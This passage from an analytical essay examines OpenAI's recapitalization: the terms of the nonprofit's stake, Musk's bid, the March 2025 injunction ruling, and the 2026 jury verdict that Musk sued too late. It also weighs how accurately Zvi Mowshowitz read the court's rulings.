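The uncertainty about the caps is a bigger problem. If the $272 billion threshold rose by 20% a year, as the caps reportedly would from 2025, it would reach about $677 billion after five years, and the nonprofit's old claim on $1 trillion would fall to $323 billion. If Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment, the threshold would be about $2.8 trillion. The nonprofit would then have received only about $20 billion of the first $1 trillion, and the 26% stake would be a much better deal for it. Levine presumed that the cap was not that high. But a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also publishes,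 noticed that Microsoft's new stake was worth roughly ten times what it had invested. The warrant requires another tenfold rise, which would bring the stake to about 100 times the investment. The commenter suspected that the board had designed the warrant to replace a 100-times cap. If so, the board may have had a defensible reason for the terms, but nobody can check this while the size of the warrant is secret.

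### Replies to the charge of theft

One reader of Mowshowitz's post answered that investors since 2023 had put in money on the understanding that OpenAI would become some kind of normal company. If it did not, the reader argued, the nonprofit's old claim would be worth less than the 26%. On the figures in the table, the reader is right if keeping the old structure would have cut OpenAI's value from $500 billion to below about $402 billion. If OpenAI is equally likely to be a large success or worth nothing, the old structure would have had to cut the value of success by almost half for the argument to hold.

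OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's structure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* contrasts this with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, and that round is a poor test because its investors could demand their money back if OpenAI failed to convert. SoftBank could likewise reclaim $10 billion of its $30 billion. But after OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed". So SoftBank, at least, could apparently accept nonprofit control as long as the other changes went ahead.

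Mowshowitz found the threat of refunds unconvincing, because investors who had bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would be unlikely to ask for their money back at a valuation of $500 billion. He also thought the need for new money did not justify lifting earlier investors' caps.

OpenAI can also point out that both attorneys general let the deal proceed. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, said they had hired their own financial advisers, so they did not depend entirely on the company's figures. He called the original plan a "flagrant misappropriation" and credited the attorneys general with winning major concessions, though he still considered the outcome a "poignant loss" for the public. Their consent is evidence that the price was defensible, but weaker evidence that it was fair, because California relied on the board's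 own statement that the price was fair and officials had other things to consider. Chan Loui had predicted in February that an attorney general might give weight to keeping OpenAI and its jobs in California.

### Did the bid raise the price?

Before Musk's bid, the press expected the nonprofit to receive $30 billion to $40 billion. It ended up with $130 billion, more than Musk had offered.

Much of this increase came from OpenAI's growth. The nonprofit's share of the company barely changed from the quarter reported in October 2024. It roughly doubled from the share implied by the early 2025 figures, since $30 billion to $40 billion was only 10% to 15% of a company worth $260 billion to $300 billion. Whitmer similarly put the first proposal at roughly 10% to 20%. But the $30 billion to $40 billion figure may have been based on OpenAI's older $157 billion valuation, a quarter of which is about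 $39 billion.

Even if the share did double, there were likely causes other than Musk's bid. OpenAI said its talks with the attorneys general and civic leaders led it to keep the nonprofit in control. Mowshowitz credited public pressure and thought that *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the attorneys general, was plausibly a major factor. The bid may have given the people pressing OpenAI more leverage, but neither explanation includes it.

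Marcus had predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to justify paying less than $97 billion. OpenAI did pay more, but that minimum became easier to meet as the company grew. Musk's price was about a third of OpenAI's value in February 2025 and less than a fifth by October.

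## What happened to Musk's lawsuit, and how well did Mowshowitz read it?

Musk was already suing OpenAI when he made his bid. The suit was more dangerous to OpenAI than the bid, which the board was free to reject, because a court could order OpenAI to stop the conversion. Mowshowitz thought Musk had a strong case and eventually described the suit as the last major obstacle to OpenAI's plans.

### The claim about Musk's donations

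Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, then filed a new case in federal court on August 5. By November the case had grown to twenty-six claims, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had added two plaintiffs, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board. The defendants included Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, OpenAI, twenty related companies and Microsoft. The plaintiffs also named Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant because he had not answered their attempts to bring him in as a plaintiff.

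Musk's most important claim was that he had donated to the nonprofit on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a charity, and that Altman and Brockman had broken their side of the bargain. In early 2025 neither side disputed that he had given more than $44 million, though reports of the 2026 trial put the figure at $38 million.

Someone who gives a museum $1,000 and later dislikes how it spends the money usually can't sue. Musk needed to show that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets only for the purpose they were given for. California courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, which the donor can take back if the recipient breaks the condition. But Musk had no contract or gift agreement setting out terms, so he relied mainly on old emails.

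The best of them dates from September 2017, when the founders were discussing a for-profit structure. Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying a nonprofit, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for a startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI answered with evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit.

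Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the conversion until a trial settled the case. At a hearing on February 4, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned why anyone would give away so much money without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, said that Musk had been close to Altman and had made his wishes clear in emails and texts. The judge was skeptical and said that "forty-five million on a handshake" was how people end up in court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*.

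Six days later, Musk offered to buy the assets he was asking Gonzalez Rogers to protect. In a footnote to her ruling on his request for an injunction, she wrote that she did not need to consider the bid, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

### The ruling of March 4, 2025

To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win at trial, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm if he has to wait for the trial, that the balance of fairness favors him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states can accept a weaker case that he will win if the balance of fairness tips sharply in his favor.

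Musk's side asked for four orders, and Gonzalez Rogers denied them all. Three had little to do with the charity's assets. xAI accused OpenAI and Microsoft of organizing an investor boycott, but its main evidence was three newspaper articles. Musk's side also objected to two people with roles at both Microsoft and OpenAI, but both had left those roles at OpenAI before the plaintiffs complained. Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, under a California law that did not allow former members of the organization to sue.

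The last two requests failed for lack of standing, the right to bring a claim. Standing depends on who is suing and how the alleged wrong affects them, so a plaintiff can lack it even if the defendant broke the law.

The judge was much less dismissive of the remaining request, which was to stop the conversion. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough to meet the high burden for an injunction. She considered it "a toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

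Her view of the other requirements depended on whether there was a trust. If there was, she wrote, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and the balance of fairness would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She also agreed that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when public money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. The public money here was the tax deduction that donors to a charity can claim, which in effect helped to pay for OpenAI's early work. If a donor who pays tax at 37% gives $10 million and deducts all of it, the government collects $3.7 million less in tax.

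Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold a trial that fall on the conversion, citing the public interest and the harm an unlawful conversion could do. The other claims would have to wait, since she doubted the whole case could be ready before 2027 or 2028.

### Was it a defeat for Musk?

Most headlines reported a loss for Musk. Law360 called its report *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and Fortune (2025) also led with the denial, though it mentioned the offer of a fast trial in the same sentence. Local reporters in California saw more in the ruling. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quotes Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford. He took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust", and perhaps a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence.

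Mowshowitz went much further, writing in that week's newsletter, under the heading "Not So Fast, OpenAI", that the conversion could be in serious legal trouble. He considered it technically true but "highly misleading" to say Musk had lost, since a plaintiff gets a preliminary injunction only if he is "exceedingly likely to win at trial".

As Mowshowitz read the ruling, the judge thought Musk was probably right that the conversion was improper, but she was unsure whether his donations gave him standing to sue. If they did, Mowshowitz thought Musk would be a very strong favorite, "implicitly 75%+ and maybe 90%". The attorneys general of California and Delaware certainly had standing, and he thought the judge had gone out of her way to remind them of this. He added that OpenAI's directors could no longer claim ignorance. If a court later found that the nonprofit had received too little, they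 might be personally liable for sums that would bankrupt them.

Much of this resembles an analysis by Garrison Lovely in The Obsolete Newsletter, which Mowshowitz recommended to his readers. The odds there come from an unnamed former OpenAI employee, who put Musk's chances on the merits at "definitely over 75%" if he had standing and added that 90% wasn't crazy. Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave no odds. Mowshowitz called the numbers implicit in her ruling, which made an outsider's guess look like her own view. The warning about personal liability also appears in Lovely's article, where Michael Dorff of UCLA explains it. The legal point is reasonable, but Gonzalez Rogers did not discuss it.

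A pseudonymous blogger soon challenged the optimistic reading on a forum for effective altruists. The blogger had no legal training and was disagreeing with people who had consulted experts, but the central objection is correct. The question the judge called a toss-up was whether a trust existed, which is part of the merits. She dealt with standing separately, in a footnote, and found Musk's standing sufficient for the time being. She also refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. A commenter on Mowshowitz's own post made the same objection and asked him which passages supported his conclusions.

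The mistake changes what the ruling meant for OpenAI. The judge had not decided whether there was a trust for OpenAI to break. If standing had been the only doubt, she would have been close to saying that the conversion was illegal and that OpenAI might escape only because the wrong person had sued. Her remarks about harm and the public interest assumed that a trust existed, and she had to discuss both subjects because they are part of the test for an injunction.

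The two issues are easy to confuse because they overlap. The judge accepted Musk's standing as a "settlor", someone who creates a trust, so if his donations had not created one, he would have lost both his claim and his standing.

Mowshowitz was also wrong on two smaller points. He said the judge repeatedly reminded the attorneys general that they could sue, but she mentioned California's mainly when explaining who may bring a self-dealing claim, and she never mentioned Delaware's. He also exaggerated how hard it is to get an injunction. Musk needed to show that he was likely to win, or possibly less than that if the other factors strongly favored him, so his failure was worse news for him than Mowshowitz suggested.

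Still, Mowshowitz was right that the ruling was bad for OpenAI. Dorff told Lovely it was "a big win for Musk", because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly. The blogger agreed that OpenAI had probably hoped to get rid of the claim and now had to defend against it at trial.

The attorneys general were also in a stronger position than Musk because they could rely on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation without proving that Altman had promised Musk anything. The certificate, which the judge quoted when she considered the public interest, states that OpenAI is "not organized for the private gain of any person". When OpenAI agreed two months later to leave the nonprofit in control, it credited its talks with the attorneys general and did not mention the ruling.

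By October 2025 both officials had allowed the recapitalization to go ahead. Mowshowitz called Musk's suit the "last major obstacle" and repeated that standing was at issue but that the judge had "made clear that the suit otherwise has merit". This still overstated her finding, which was only that the claim was serious enough for a trial. His view of the suit's importance was better supported, since it could still have undone a deal that the regulators had accepted. He still expected the deal to survive.

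### The trial

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. By then Musk was pursuing only a few of his original claims, mainly breach of charitable trust. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning the defendants had kept benefits they had no fair right to, and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

Musk wanted the court to unwind the recapitalization and remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Reports differ on how much money he wanted. Bloomberg Government put it at tens of billions of dollars, while Goldman (2026) gave $150 billion in the title of her article, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) called the amount unspecified but reported that it would go to OpenAI's charitable arm. If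 so, Musk was asking the court for what Mowshowitz believed the bid was meant to achieve, a larger payment to the nonprofit. An extra $150 billion would have more than doubled what the nonprofit received in October.

Few lawyers seem to have shared Mowshowitz's confidence in the case. During the trial, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote that most legal analysts considered it weak and expected Musk to lose. Marcus quoted this assessment in *What matters (or should matter), at the Musk-OpenAI trial*, but thought the evidence had since shifted toward Musk because the court had just heard about Brockman's diary. Marcus thought Brockman's testimony showed that Brockman had deceived Musk about being committed to the nonprofit. OpenAI maintained that Musk had brought the suit to hurt a competitor.

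The jury never had to decide between these accounts, because OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. The statute of limitations gave him three years to sue. He sued on August 5, 2024, so his claims were too old if he had known about the conduct behind them before August 5, 2021.

Musk testified that he came to understand what was happening at OpenAI in three phases, the last beginning around 2022, as The Ringer (2026) reported. That would have put his suit within the time limit. But the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

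Musk's suit could come too late to stop OpenAI's restructuring, even though he filed it more than a year before the restructuring was completed, because his complaint was about OpenAI's whole turn toward profit, which began years earlier. OpenAI publicly announced its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk was already worrying about the founders' plans in 2017, in emails he later offered as evidence. Those emails helped him argue that there had been a promise, but they also made it harder for him to say that he had only recently begun to suspect it would be broken.

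On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline. The verdict form, which both sides had accepted in advance, put the question of the time limit first. Once the jurors decided that the claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment were too late, they had no reason to continue. The California news site Local News Matters reported that the claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust.

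The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she adopted its verdict the same day and dismissed Musk's claims. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Goldman reported that the judge had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

As a result, the question the judge had called a toss-up in March 2025 remained open. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one. A commentary from the University of Western Australia, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, treats the outcome as evidence that private individuals are poorly placed to enforce a nonprofit's duties. Musk's case supports this, since he had more money for lawyers than almost anyone and still lost before the jury reached his main accusation.

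The verdict shows why Mowshowitz's estimate of 75% to 90% was too high, though not that he was wrong about the merits. He did not mention the time limit in March or October 2025, and he could not have learned of the problem from the judge's ruling, which did not discuss it either. But that ruling was on a preliminary injunction, made on what she called a "cursory record", so many possible defenses were still untested, and his estimate allowed little chance that one would succeed.

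Mowshowitz seems to have lost interest in the case by the trial. In the table of contents of *AI #168*, published just before the verdict, he promised only "brief coverage". In the news summary that opens the next issue, he reported in one sentence that the court had dismissed the case because Musk waited too long.

Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported. To win, he would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late and then prove that there was a trust. OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, remained on course to go public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

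In June, another federal judge dismissed a separate suit, unrelated to the nonprofit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).
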